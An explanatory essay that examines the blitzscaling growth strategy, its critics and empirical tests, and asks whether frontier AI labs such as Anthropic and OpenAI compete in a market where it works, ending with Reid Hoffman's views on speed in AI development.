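# Blitzscaling and AI: growth over efficiency in the race between frontier labs

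## What does blitzscaling claim, and how well has the claim held up?

Blitzscaling is a business strategy that puts speed ahead of efficiency, under uncertainty, to be first to reach dominant scale. The name comes from the blitzkrieg, the German "lightning war" of the Second World War. Reid Hoffman and the entrepreneur and writer Chris Yeh taught the idea in a class at Stanford University and popularised it in a 2018 book. Hoffman cofounded LinkedIn, invests through the venture capital firm Greylock Partners, and was an early backer of OpenAI. Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher, criticised the book in 2019 and extended his criticism to AI companies in 2024.

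### Four kinds of growth

*Blitzscaling* (Hoffman and Yeh, 2018) presents the strategy as a set of techniques for very rapid growth that "prioritize speed over efficiency in an environment of uncertainty". A company gives up efficiency when it overpays for customers, hires carelessly or lets parts of the product break. It acts under uncertainty when it does so before it knows whether the sacrifice will be worthwhile. *The Blitzscaling Basics* (Hoffman and Yeh, 2019), an article adapted from the book, separates four kinds of growth by whether a company puts speed or efficiency first and whether it does so under certainty or uncertainty.

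| | Under uncertainty | Under certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency first | Classic startup growth | Classic scaleup growth |
| Speed first | Blitzscaling | Fastscaling |

In classic startup growth, a young company spends little while it looks for evidence that demand for its product is strong enough to build a business on (product-market fit). In classic scaleup growth, an established firm approves a project only if the expected return exceeds the cost of the capital. A fastscaling company overspends, as a blitzscaling company does, but unlike the blitzscaling company it knows roughly what each new customer costs and will bring in, so banks are happy to finance it.

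Hoffman and Yeh treat the four kinds of growth as stages. They say Google and Facebook grew efficiently until they had product-market fit, blitzscaled until they dominated their markets, and then slowed to fastscaling and finally to classic scaleup growth. Their main example of blitzscaling is Amazon, which grew from 151 employees and $5.1 million in revenue in 1996 to 7,600 employees and $1.64 billion in 1999.

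Fast growth alone does not count as blitzscaling, and Hoffman does not recommend the strategy to everyone. *Reid Hoffman on Blitzscaling* (2021), an interview for the Singaporean investment fund GIC, presents it as a response to competition and not as a goal in itself. Hoffman told Marinova in *Hey Reid Hoffman, What Is Blitzscaling?* (2018) that a company with no competitors and no need for a critical mass of users should fastscale instead, and should keep measuring what its customers cost. In a webinar summarised in McKinsey's *Reid Hoffman and Chris Yeh share four ways to 'blitzscale' your business*, he and Yeh said that a company should stop blitzscaling only when competitors can no longer catch up.

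### Why the lead should last

Wasting money to get big makes sense only if the first company to get big benefits more from its size than the second does. Hoffman and Yeh call the first company's lasting lead the first-scaler advantage. Unlike the older idea of a first-mover advantage, it doesn't require the winner to have entered the market first. Hoffman described it as "Not first mover, but first to scale" in Greylock's *Blitzscaling From Startup to Scaleup* (2019).

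The main mechanism is the network effect, in which a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Each new host on Airbnb, where people rent out rooms and homes, makes the site slightly more useful to guests, and each new guest makes it more useful to hosts. A competing site starts with few of either, so neither group has much reason to switch. Hoffman and Yeh point to eBay, which opened in 1995 and still dominated online trade between individuals two decades later.

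Bill Gates adds a second mechanism in the foreword to the book. A company with many users learns early what works and what does not, so it can improve its product while competitors are still waiting for users.

Companies that reach scale also find it easier to raise money and hire. Investors become more confident that the business works and commit more capital, which pays for further growth. Skilled employees are attracted to the market leader because its shares may make them rich and it is less likely to collapse than a new startup. Hoffman and Yeh compare Twitter with the blogging service Tumblr. Twitter hired an executive who had seen rapid growth at Google, and it reached a peak value of nearly $37 billion. Tumblr could not find such people in New York and sold itself to Yahoo for about $1 billion. Hoffman and Yeh admit that luck may explain some of the difference.

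Some of these mechanisms are more durable than others. A competitor cannot easily buy a network of hosts and guests, but investors and employees act on expectations and can leave when those change. Yahoo is an awkward case because Hoffman and Yeh themselves describe it as a company that blitzscaled and then faded.

### Four conditions and two limits

The book lists four "growth factors" that a business model needs. The market must be large. The company must have a cheap and fast way to reach customers, either through an existing network or because users recruit each other. It needs a high gross margin, which is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. According to Shortform's summary, *Blitzscaling Book*, software margins are often above 60%, while restaurant margins are low. Finally, the company should have network effects or some other advantage that grows with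 size.

Four Minute Books' *Blitzscaling Summary* lists product-market fit and operational scalability as the two "growth limiters" that work against these. If customers do not much want the product, extra spending only reaches more people who do not want it. The messaging company Slack raised $17 million in the nearly five years between its founding and its launch, then another $163 million within eight months of launching to strong demand. Operational scalability is whether the organisation can keep up with its own sales. By Hoffman and Yeh's account, the software company Oracle nearly went bankrupt in the early 1990s because it had pursued sales while its technology and finance departments fell behind.

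Neglecting margins has ruined many imitators. According to Software Engineering Daily's *Blitzscaling with Chris Yeh*, many food delivery startups cut prices to win loyalty, lost money on their orders, and found that the customers were not loyal.

These conditions are hard to use as a checklist. A company that had confirmed all of them would no longer face much uncertainty, and by blitzscaling's own definitions it would be fastscaling. A blitzscaler has to guess at one or more. Hoffman advised Marinova to watch whether investors will write large cheques and whether talented people want to join, but he conceded that "you only fully know once you get close to the destination". Blitzscaling also needs that money and those recruits to work at all, so attracting them is weak evidence that the underlying business is sound.

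### PayPal and Airbnb

Hoffman was an executive at PayPal, the online payments company, when it made such a guess. In 2000 its use was growing by 5% a day, which meant doubling about every two weeks. PayPal let people pay by credit card for free and covered the card companies' fee of about 3%. It lost about $3 on a $100 payment, and these losses doubled each time payments did. Hoffman recalls telling Peter Thiel, then the chief executive, that they could not lose money as quickly by throwing hundred-dollar bills off the roof. PayPal also let customers' complaints pile up, reasoning that people who needed the service would put up with this for a while.

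Two changes rescued PayPal. It persuaded most customers to pay by bank transfer, which cost the company far less than card payments, and it began charging businesses to accept PayPal. eBay, whose users had made the service a success, then bought the company for $1.5 billion.

The second change fits the theory well, since businesses were unlikely to pay to reach a small user base. The first fits less well, because PayPal could probably have steered people towards bank transfers when it was smaller, and lost less money. But a more careful company might have lost eBay's users to a competitor in the meantime. Either way, PayPal was only hoping for high gross margins when it started to blitzscale.

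A competitor pushed Airbnb to grow quickly. In early 2011 Airbnb had forty employees, one office and $7 million in funding, and had just passed its millionth booking. Oliver, Marc and Alexander Samwer, three German brothers whose business was copying American internet companies, then backed a near-identical site called Wimdu. It had $90 million, and within weeks it had hired four hundred people and opened twenty European offices. The Samwers offered to sell Wimdu for a 25% stake in Airbnb. The discount site Groupon had accepted a similar deal the year before, for about a tenth of its own value.

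Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, believed that a travel site without Europe could not survive. He refused the Samwers' offer, as Hoffman and others had advised, and raised $112 million. Airbnb then bought a smaller German imitator. By the spring of 2012 it had nine international offices, and bookings had grown tenfold since February 2011. Chesky later said that the Samwers "forced us to scale faster than we ever would have".

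Hoffman and Yeh open their book with this story as proof of what blitzscaling can do. The story explains persuasively why a firm might have no comfortable alternative, but it is weaker evidence that speed wins, because Wimdu was scaling even faster and lost. Unlike Wimdu, Airbnb had four years of work on its product and a network that already functioned. Hoffman, whose firm had invested in Airbnb, gave that network as his reason for expecting Airbnb to win.

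### O'Reilly's objection

In early 2019 O'Reilly's *The fundamental problem with Silicon Valley's favorite growth strategy* described blitzscaling as "survivorship bias masquerading as a strategy". Survivorship bias is the error of studying only winners. For every PayPal, O'Reilly wrote, there are hundreds or thousands of dotcom companies that also grew without knowing where the money would come from, and never found a source.

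O'Reilly also disputed the success stories, arguing that Google, Facebook and Amazon grew because of their products, not because they spent heavily to buy customers. Google raised only $36 million before it went public and was already very profitable by then. Facebook raised $2.3 billion but had run close to break-even from early on. Amazon took $108 million in venture capital and then borrowed against its strong cash flow.

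O'Reilly's example of real blitzscaling is ride-hailing. Sunil Paul had filed a patent on the idea in 2000, and in 2012 his company Sidecar launched a service in which ordinary people drove passengers in their own cars. Lyft followed about three months later. Uber announced its version the day before Lyft's launch, with little more than a press release ready. Sidecar raised $35.5 million in all, almost exactly as much as Google, and closed in 2015, by which time Uber had raised $7.3 billion and Lyft $2 billion. By early 2019 Uber's total was $24.3 billion and Lyft's $4.9 billion, and neither made a profit. O'Reilly complains that investors picked the winners before customers could. He adds that Uber's lead became a burden, because in a price war the company with more passengers pays for more discounts.

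Uber's history supports Hoffman and Yeh on one point, since the pioneer lost and the first company to scale won. Uber's later profits partly resolve O'Reilly's question of whether the prize was worth the cost. The company took more than ten years from its founding to become profitable, the management professor Saerom (Ronnie) Lee told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. Lee credits a long period of cheap capital that startups are unlikely to see again soon.

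O'Reilly's examples of patient growth, such as the email company Mailchimp, are survivors too, and he does not count the patient companies that failed. Hoffman and Yeh also allow for companies like Google that pay for rapid growth out of rapidly growing revenue instead of outside money, which answers the point about the $36 million. But if a profitable company that reinvests its earnings counts as a blitzscaler, so does almost any fast-growing success, and the list of famous examples proves little.

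O'Reilly thinks the book explains well when blitzscaling makes sense, and he calls it a good strategy for Airbnb, which had strong network effects and a clear path to profit. He also concedes that competition can force a company to grow fast, and that Uber, Lyft and Airbnb might never have got past regulators at a slower pace. He launched an early web portal himself in 1993 and sold it to AOL in 1995 because he did not want to raise the capital needed to keep up. Yahoo raised the capital and took the market, as Hoffman would have predicted, but then lost it to Google, which is hard to reconcile with a lasting first-scaler advantage.

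Hoffman and Yeh replied that March. According to its subtitle, Hoffman's published response (2019) is about how to grow "quickly, not recklessly", and the book has a part on responsible blitzscaling. Neither point shows whether the strategy works on average. Answering that requires a sample that includes the companies that tried it and failed.

### What happens to startups that scale early

Companies do not announce when they begin to scale, so Lee and Kim (2024), in *When do startups scale?*, treated a startup's first job posting for a manager or salesperson as the sign. Their data covered 6.3 million postings from more than 38,000 American startups founded after 2010.

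The average startup scaled after four years. Those that scaled within six to twelve months of their founding were 20% to 40% more likely to fail. This increase is relative, so if 30 in 100 of the other startups failed, 36 to 42 in 100 of the early scalers would fail. Lee and Kim looked for a compensating benefit but found no evidence that early scalers were more likely to be acquired or go public.

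They explain the result as a trade-off between two risks. Scaling early lowers the risk that someone copies the idea first, but raises the risk of committing to a wrong idea, because changing course is harder once a company has a sales force and managers. Early scalers also ran fewer A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on different users. *Experimentation and Startup Performance* (Koning, Hasan and Chatterji, 2019) had linked such testing to younger ventures failing faster and older ones being more likely to scale, which suggests that testing helps founders drop bad ideas sooner.

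Hoffman and Yeh could fairly answer that many of these companies broke their rules. They tell founders to find product-market fit first, and few startups have it in their first year. Slack would count as a late scaler. On this reading, Lee and Kim measured the harm of premature scaling, which the book also warns against. This reply is good but incomplete, since Hoffman also told Marinova that blitzscalers launch while still working on their business plan. The association with failure was also strongest among platform companies, which connect groups of users and should benefit most from network effects.

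A second reply is that blitzscaling is a bet on a very rare and very large win, and the study counted exits without capturing the size of the largest. O'Reilly quotes an estimate that 0.07% of venture-backed startups become "unicorns", worth $1 billion or more. At that rate, a sample of 38,000 would contain about 27. Early scaling could double a startup's odds of becoming a unicorn and barely change the study's averages. An investor with a hundred companies might accept that bet, but a founder with one has much less reason to. The study is also observational, so founders who hire salespeople in their first year may differ from others in ways that themselves lead to failure.

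Tidhar and Eisenhardt (2020), in *Measure Twice, Cut Once*, followed fewer companies much more closely. They matched six online fashion startups into three pairs with similar business models (personal styling, rental and second-hand sales) and drew on 103 interviews. In each pair, the company that waited to grow until it had a simple sale it could expect to make at a profit became large and profitable, with revenues between $80 million and $300 million. The three that pursued growth first grew quickly at the start, but never made a profit and exited. One of the successful companies had turned itself around partway, which strengthens the case that the order of steps made the difference. Still, the study covers only six companies in one industry, all handling physical goods, and the researchers built their theory from the same cases that support it.

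### A model of getting big too fast

Unlike those two studies, *Getting Big Too Fast* (Sterman, Henderson and colleagues, 2007) explains why growing aggressively might fail even when size does bring an advantage. It simulates two identical firms selling a new product. Each firm's costs fall by 30% every time its cumulative output doubles, so the larger firm ends up with lower costs. An aggressive firm cuts prices and builds capacity for at least 80% of the market. A conservative firm aims for half the market and accepts a smaller share if it fears having too much capacity.

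The simulation covered forty years under two sets of assumptions. In one, firms could adjust capacity instantly. In the other, capacity took a year on average to adjust, and managers forecast demand by extending recent growth. The table shows the present value of each firm's profits in billions of dollars. In the middle row, the aggressive firm is listed first.

| Strategies | Slow market, instant capacity | Fast market, instant capacity | Slow market, delayed capacity | Fast market, delayed capacity |
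|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both aggressive | 3.2 each | 6.5 each | −7.0 each | −19.7 each |
| One of each | 5.1 and 2.1 | 9.4 and 4.8 | 4.8 and 0.9 | −1.7 and 0.2 |
| Both conservative | 3.8 each | 7.6 each | 3.5 each | 1.9 each |

When firms can add capacity instantly, each does better by being aggressive, whatever the other does, although both would earn more if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it matches Hoffman's picture of a company that must blitzscale because its competitor might.

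With delay, an aggressive firm in the slow market still beats a conservative one, but two aggressive firms both lose heavily. Sterman and colleagues also call this a prisoner's dilemma, but their figures fit a game of chicken, because a firm facing an aggressive competitor earns 0.9 if it is conservative and loses 7.0 if it is aggressive too. In the fast market, the conservative strategy is better against either type of competitor.

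The losses come when the boom ends. Both firms order capacity expecting growth to continue. Once most people who want the product have bought it, sales fall to replacement purchases, but new capacity keeps arriving. The aggressive firm has built the most capacity and soon uses less than half of it, while prices drop. It gets the cost advantage it wanted, finishing with unit costs 57% below its competitor's, but still loses money. Sterman and colleagues compare this to the fibre-optic equipment maker JDS Uniphase, which expanded through the late 1990s, lost roughly $60 billion between 2001 and 2003, and cut 81% of its workforce.

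The aggressive firm is at a disadvantage in the model because it cannot reuse spare capacity for a new product and the pool of possible customers never grows. Other assumptions help the firm, since competitors cannot copy what it learns and it cannot go bankrupt. The model includes falling costs but not network effects, and its parameter values are chosen to resemble consumer electronics such as camcorders.

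Hoffman and Yeh's best reply is that they mainly had software in mind, which a company can distribute almost without limit and correct within days. The simulation partly supports them. When Sterman and colleagues cut the capacity delay from a year to six months, the aggressive strategy stayed profitable at considerably higher rates of market growth. The reply doesn't apply to a company that has to build factories or anything else that takes years to finish.

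## Do frontier AI labs compete in a market where blitzscaling should work?

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, meet three of Hoffman and Yeh's four conditions reasonably well. Their market is large, they reach customers quickly, and they can earn high gross margins. The evidence is much weaker for the fourth, an advantage that grows with size and keeps customers from leaving.

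The best figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It disclosed its accounts in October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American regulators require before a company first sells shares to the public. It added its third-quarter results a week later and went public in November. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is still private, so its figures come from journalists who have seen its documents or spoken to people who have.

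### Revenue and distribution

Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025 (Parekh, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*). It took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's revenue grew from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025 (TechSpot, 2026, *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*). The company expects about $35 billion for 2026 and $105 billion for 2027 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*).

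| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2024 | $3.7 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Revenue, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |

OpenAI was the first lab to reach scale, and in 2025 it still earned nearly three times as much as Anthropic, but within a year Anthropic was earning 1.7 times as much as OpenAI. A strong first-scaler advantage should have made this reversal very difficult.

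Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth has since slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, according to calculations by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. If the slower rate lasted, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year, but Anthropic has told investors to expect a decline.

Labs can use other companies' networks to reach customers. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These marketplaces help explain how the number of customers paying Anthropic more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900 in twelve months, according to figures from the filing in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). But all three cloud companies compete with Anthropic for users, and they can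 easily sell rivals' models in their marketplaces. Amazon, an early investor in Anthropic, expanded its customers' access to OpenAI's models in the spring of 2026.

### Margins after computing costs

Customers paid Anthropic $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, and the company spent $2.4 billion serving them, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). That is a gross margin of about 85%, higher than at many software companies. *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* (Palazzolo) treated the margin as an answer to people who doubted that AI could be profitable.

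The figure leaves out the computing power that trains the next model. A software company could cut back on development for a year and keep most of its customers. A lab that stopped training would soon have an outdated model to sell, so part of its research budget is a cost of keeping the customers it has. By Parekh's figures, Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing of all kinds for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. On this stricter measure, it still had more than half its revenue left in the later quarter to pay for staff and other expenses.

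Anthropic fell to an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. It needed more computing power than it had reserved, so it rented $5 billion worth at short notice, which costs far more than capacity under its long contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company blaming the loss mainly on these rentals and on $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. Lower prices and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the quarter before.

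OpenAI's finances look much more like Uber's. Its third-quarter loss means it spent about $2.35 for every dollar it earned. It spent $34 billion in all of 2025, according to Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80% more than an earlier forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027.

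By contrast, Anthropic's operations generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. Like Google in its early years, Anthropic pays for its growth largely out of revenue. OpenAI is the clearer case of blitzscaling, and it has lost the revenue lead.

### Fixed costs and customers who can leave

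Anthropic is gambling through its purchase commitments, which total $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Of this, $70 billion falls due within twelve months, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, it would bring in about $68 billion over a year, all of which would go to those payments.

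Anthropic's first filing described $630 billion in large contracts, and Tully found that the company cannot cancel 70% of them by value. By contrast, about 80% of its revenue comes from businesses that pay according to use, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had contracts to buy about $10.8 billion more from Anthropic, less than it earned in that quarter. Kahn reports that Anthropic now offers discounts to customers who commit to a minimum for several years.

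Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its share sale then raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Despite this cushion, its position resembles that of the aggressive firm in Sterman and colleagues' simulation, in which new capacity took a year on average to arrive. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Deutscher's *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (2026). Hoffman and Yeh's defence of software companies does not cover such delays.

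The labs' situation differs from the simulation in two ways. Ordering too little computing power has also proved expensive, as the third quarter showed. And unlike the simulated firms, a lab with too much can rent it out, but only while other companies are short. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) described rental prices rising by about 30% in the early months of the year, but The Information has since reported unsold servers and falling rates.

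### What keeps customers from leaving

Someone who uses Claude to write code gains almost nothing directly when a stranger starts using it too, whereas an Airbnb host gains from every new guest. Labs may learn from how people use their models, but customers benefit only if this produces a better model than a competitor can make by other means.

Switching costs are a more plausible barrier. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note from an investment data firm, puts Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, at 54% of the market for AI coding in large companies. These companies have built it into their compliance procedures and the systems that test and release their software. PitchBook believes that switching costs last, whereas a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to twelve months.

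Anthropic's figures seem to support this. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, which means that the customers it had a year earlier had increased their total spending roughly ninefold. But this number would rise whether customers were delighted with the product or stuck with it. It also covers a year in which companies were discovering what AI agents could do, so it does not show how they would respond to a better offer from a competitor.

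Buyers' comments to journalists suggest weaker ties. According to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*, IT departments are avoiding long commitments so that they can change suppliers, and several Wall Street banks want to offer their employees models from more than one lab. Some customers are considering giving up frontier models altogether. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best models by some months and usually cost less. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential" in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

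Consumers probably switch AI providers less readily than businesses do, since few people compare chatbots before asking a question. Habit should therefore help OpenAI most. But Google still took some of ChatGPT's market share when its Gemini models improved, and OpenAI missed its own targets for users and revenue in early 2026. Google also benefits from habit, because people already use its search engine and phones.

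### O'Reilly's "Uber problem"

Even if customers can leave this easily, investors might still decide which labs survive by funding some and not others. In *AI Has an Uber Problem*, O'Reilly (2024) argued that this was already happening. He compared venture capital to central planning because a few very wealthy investors choose a company early, the company uses their money to win customers by selling below cost, and companies with better ideas run out of money before the public can try them. Investors can also keep a company private for years, which delays its valuation by public investors.

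O'Reilly would have preferred many ride-hailing startups to try different prices, pay for drivers and business models over a much longer period. The survivors would have been the ones that most riders and drivers chose, which is what he means by true product-market fit. He feared that AI would also skip this period of experimentation. Investors who put billions into a model expect a hundredfold return, and he doubted that the labs could provide it without crushing their competitors. Much of the money also came from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which gave these incumbents a say in who would succeed. OpenAI was also moving quickly into profitable uses such as programming and image generation, where he wanted hundreds of smaller companies to experiment.

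O'Reilly approves of the large investments in Tesla and SpaceX, which spent the money on research, factories, cars and rockets until their businesses could support themselves. He objects to Uber's use of investors' money to subsidize rides. The satellites and smartphones that made ride-hailing possible already existed, so most of Uber's capital went into buying market share.

Anthropic's spending is mostly of the kind O'Reilly approves of. Its customers pay several times what it costs to serve them, and it uses far more of its computing budget for other work, mainly developing models, than for serving them. OpenAI is harder to classify. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026, but the published totals do not separate research from the cost of serving free ChatGPT users. The free service is a subsidy in O'Reilly's sense, even if OpenAI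 also learns from it.

The distinction is less clear for AI than for rockets. SpaceX can keep flying a rocket design for years, but a lab may have to replace a model within months. If several labs spend heavily on research just to match each other and then cut their prices, much of that money benefits customers, as Uber's discounts did.

Customers have also had more influence than O'Reilly expected. Sidecar lost because it lacked money, but Anthropic overtook OpenAI even though, according to Epoch AI, it spent only a little over 40% as much on cloud computing in both 2024 and 2025. O'Reilly had cited early reports on Anthropic's operating margins as a sign that the leading labs might need a monopoly to pay investors back. Those margins have since improved a great deal without a monopoly. By December 2026, OpenAI had to give investors more time to join a $20 billion funding round.

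A narrower version of his complaint still holds. Customers chose between two labs that investors had already given billions, and both labs rely on the large cloud companies for computing power. Nobody can know which smaller competitors would have done well with the same support.

### A lead that keeps changing hands

OpenAI appeared unbeatable until the autumn of 2025. According to Axios, Google then took the lead with Gemini, and Anthropic, after its coding tool became popular, overtook OpenAI in sales to businesses by the spring of 2026. OpenAI responded with GPT-5.5 and a much improved coding model. Mowshowitz says Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter because users disliked several versions of Claude and OpenAI's Astra model impressed them. In late October, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon, which beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on several benchmarks.

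A winner-take-all market, in which one company or very few end up with nearly all the customers or profit, can look like this in its early years, as the search engine market did before Google. But AI customers have reasons to keep several suppliers in business. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that a single dominant lab would be the greater worry, partly because governments need to be able to choose among suppliers. Hoffman also thinks that both companies can win.

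Access to computing power could reduce the number of serious competitors without reducing it to one. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. If OpenAI and Anthropic had 20% between them and their combined share grew by a third each year, it would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% within five, leaving newcomers to compete for the rest.

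That would protect the leaders from new entrants, but not from each other or from Google, which owns about a quarter of all AI computing power. OpenAI lost its lead despite having more computing power than Anthropic. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 AI chips, while Anthropic probably had just over a million. Anthropic's revenue grew first, and that revenue then helped it secure more chips.

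### AI that speeds up its maker's research

A lab with the best model can use it to build the next one sooner, then repeat the process with the new model. Hoffman and Yeh did not have this in mind when they wrote their book, but it might be the closest thing in AI to a network effect. Mowshowitz reads it as the core of Anthropic's business plan, since the company told investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed to automate its own research.

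In its amended filing, quoted by Rijo, Anthropic says that it "may imminently meet" its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The statement is partly a forecast, because it rests on internal estimates and on what the company expects from future models, and Anthropic made it when it was about to sell shares. Its models already carry out some research tasks automatically, and Deutscher reports that it is considering whether to require human approval for some of these tasks. But Anthropic was describing only itself, so its statement does not establish that it is accelerating faster than OpenAI or Google.

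Faster research does not automatically produce a lasting lead either. Suppose a lab's pace doubles once its models reach a certain level, and a rival is six months behind. The leader pulls away for six months, until the rival reaches the same level and doubles its own pace. From then on, the rival is twice as far behind in ability as it was at the start, but still six months behind in time.

The delay itself would grow only if the leader had something the rival could not get by reaching the same level, such as enough computing power to run many more automated researchers. The wider gap in ability could matter a great deal to customers who need the best model available, but it would matter little to those whose work an older model already does well.

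### Inflection and xAI

Two other labs had money and moved quickly, but neither took the lead in frontier AI. One was Inflection, which Hoffman co-founded in 2022 with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and the researcher Karén Simonyan. Inflection launched a chatbot called Pi in May 2023 and raised $1.3 billion the next month. In March 2024, Suleyman and Simonyan left for Microsoft, along with much of the staff.

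Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, expanded its computing capacity even faster. Its two Colossus data centres in Memphis had the equivalent of about 550,000 H100s by the end of 2025, less than three years after the company's founding. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of the first site and part of the second to Anthropic, a competitor, for up to $15 billion a year. Hoffman and Yeh expect scale to attract talented people, but by May 2026 all of Musk's original co-founders had left xAI.

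These cases show that capital and speed are not enough. Hoffman and Yeh never claimed they were, and could object that Inflection raised its money before it had much evidence of demand. xAI may also have been a better investment than its place in the race suggests, given $15 billion a year in rental income.

The two cases cannot show that moving fast lowered either company's chances. OpenAI and Anthropic also grew very quickly, and Inflection might have done no better at a slower pace. Choosing two companies because they disappointed also biases the comparison, just as choosing only survivors would. Lee and Kim could compare tens of thousands of startups that scaled at different times, but only a handful of companies have ever had the money to attempt a frontier model, and almost none of them tried to build one slowly.

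## What has Hoffman said about speed in AI since the book?

Hoffman has argued since 2023 that the world loses more by delaying AI than by releasing it early and fixing its faults as people use it. In 2023 he called a halt to development "foolish", and he still opposes one. But in September 2026 he called the existential risk from AI genuine and welcomed proposals to slow work on the most powerful models.

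### His stake in the labs

Hoffman backed OpenAI early and sat on its board for five years, a period he wrote about in a March 2023 essay. In 2017 he joined the board of Microsoft, which became OpenAI's main partner. He also introduced the two companies' chief executives, Sam Altman and Satya Nadella, as he recounted in an interview published by LTSE, the Long-Term Stock Exchange. Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft taps Stripe co-founder John Collison for its board* that Hoffman is leaving Microsoft's board in December 2026. Microsoft said in its filing that his decision was not due to any disagreement, according to GeekWire (2026). He wants to spend more time on Manas AI, a drug discovery company he co-founded.

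He has also invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, as his interviewer points out in Masters of Scale's *Reid Hoffman says the AI race is not a cage match*. He therefore has less reason than either company to care which one wins, and good reason to want both to keep growing. He had more at stake in 2023, because a long pause would have hurt his own lab, Inflection, which was worth $4 billion by the end of that year. These interests matter when he asks people to trust his judgement of how large a risk is, though they don't make his arguments wrong.

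### Against a pause

In March 2023 more than 1,000 people, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, signed an open letter asking labs to stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for six months. Hoffman called this a "mistaken effort" and told The New York Times that the signatories' concerns were "overblown". By September he was calling a halt "foolish" and "anti-humanist", according to Prakash (2023) in *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman dismisses calls to halt AI development as ‘foolish’*.

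Business Insider's *Reid Hoffman backs 'blitzscaling' AI for the 'elevation of humanity'* (2023) quotes a Time interview in which Hoffman said labs should blitzscale because, in a world connected by the internet and mobile phones, "speed-to-scale is who wins". He also said that every week of earlier access "causes human goodness", and mentioned climate change, pandemics and education.

Hoffman combined two arguments here. The claim about who wins gives a lab's investors a reason to hurry, even if the public gains nothing. The claim that the public benefits from earlier access would hold whichever lab won. It depends only on whether the benefits of early release exceed the harm from early faults, so it doesn't require network effects or a first-scaler advantage. Hoffman saw little such harm and called ChatGPT an "unadorned positive".

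Time's interviewer raised the problem of hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Hoffman offered to bet "any sum of money" that labs could bring them down to the error rate of human experts "within months". He named no subject, test or exact deadline, so nobody could have settled the bet as he put it. A model might make fewer mistakes than a doctor about common symptoms and still invent a court case that any lawyer would have looked up. The bet still matters to his argument, because releasing a flawed product is easier to defend if the flaws will soon be gone.

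That December he told a conference that "the real important thing is to not fumble the future". Sternlicht (2023), in *Reid Hoffman, the cofounder of LinkedIn, says not to ‘fumble the future’*, reports that Hoffman compared AI to cars, which society would not have today if it had considered only crashes and not benefits. The comparison is a good argument against forbidding AI but a weaker one against the letter, because a six-month delay would not have deprived society of cars.

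Even then, Hoffman supported some government involvement. He called President Biden's executive order on AI "exactly the kind of approach we should be taking". The order required labs to share their safety test results with the federal government.

### Bad actors and bold bets

In June 2024, the host of the venture capital podcast 20VC asked Hoffman whether people dramatically overestimate the dangers of AI, and he said yes. He called AI "a human amplifier" and said he worried much less about robots than about Vladimir Putin with AI (20VC, *Reid Hoffman*, 2024, transcript). He wanted people to concentrate on terrorists, criminals and rogue states, and to "pay attention some to the science fiction side".

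He also praised Nadella for taking "really bold risks", such as putting $1 billion into OpenAI when it was a non-profit. He said most heads of public companies would never have made that bet. It was the kind of risk a blitzscaler takes, because Microsoft's shareholders would have lost the money if the bet had failed.

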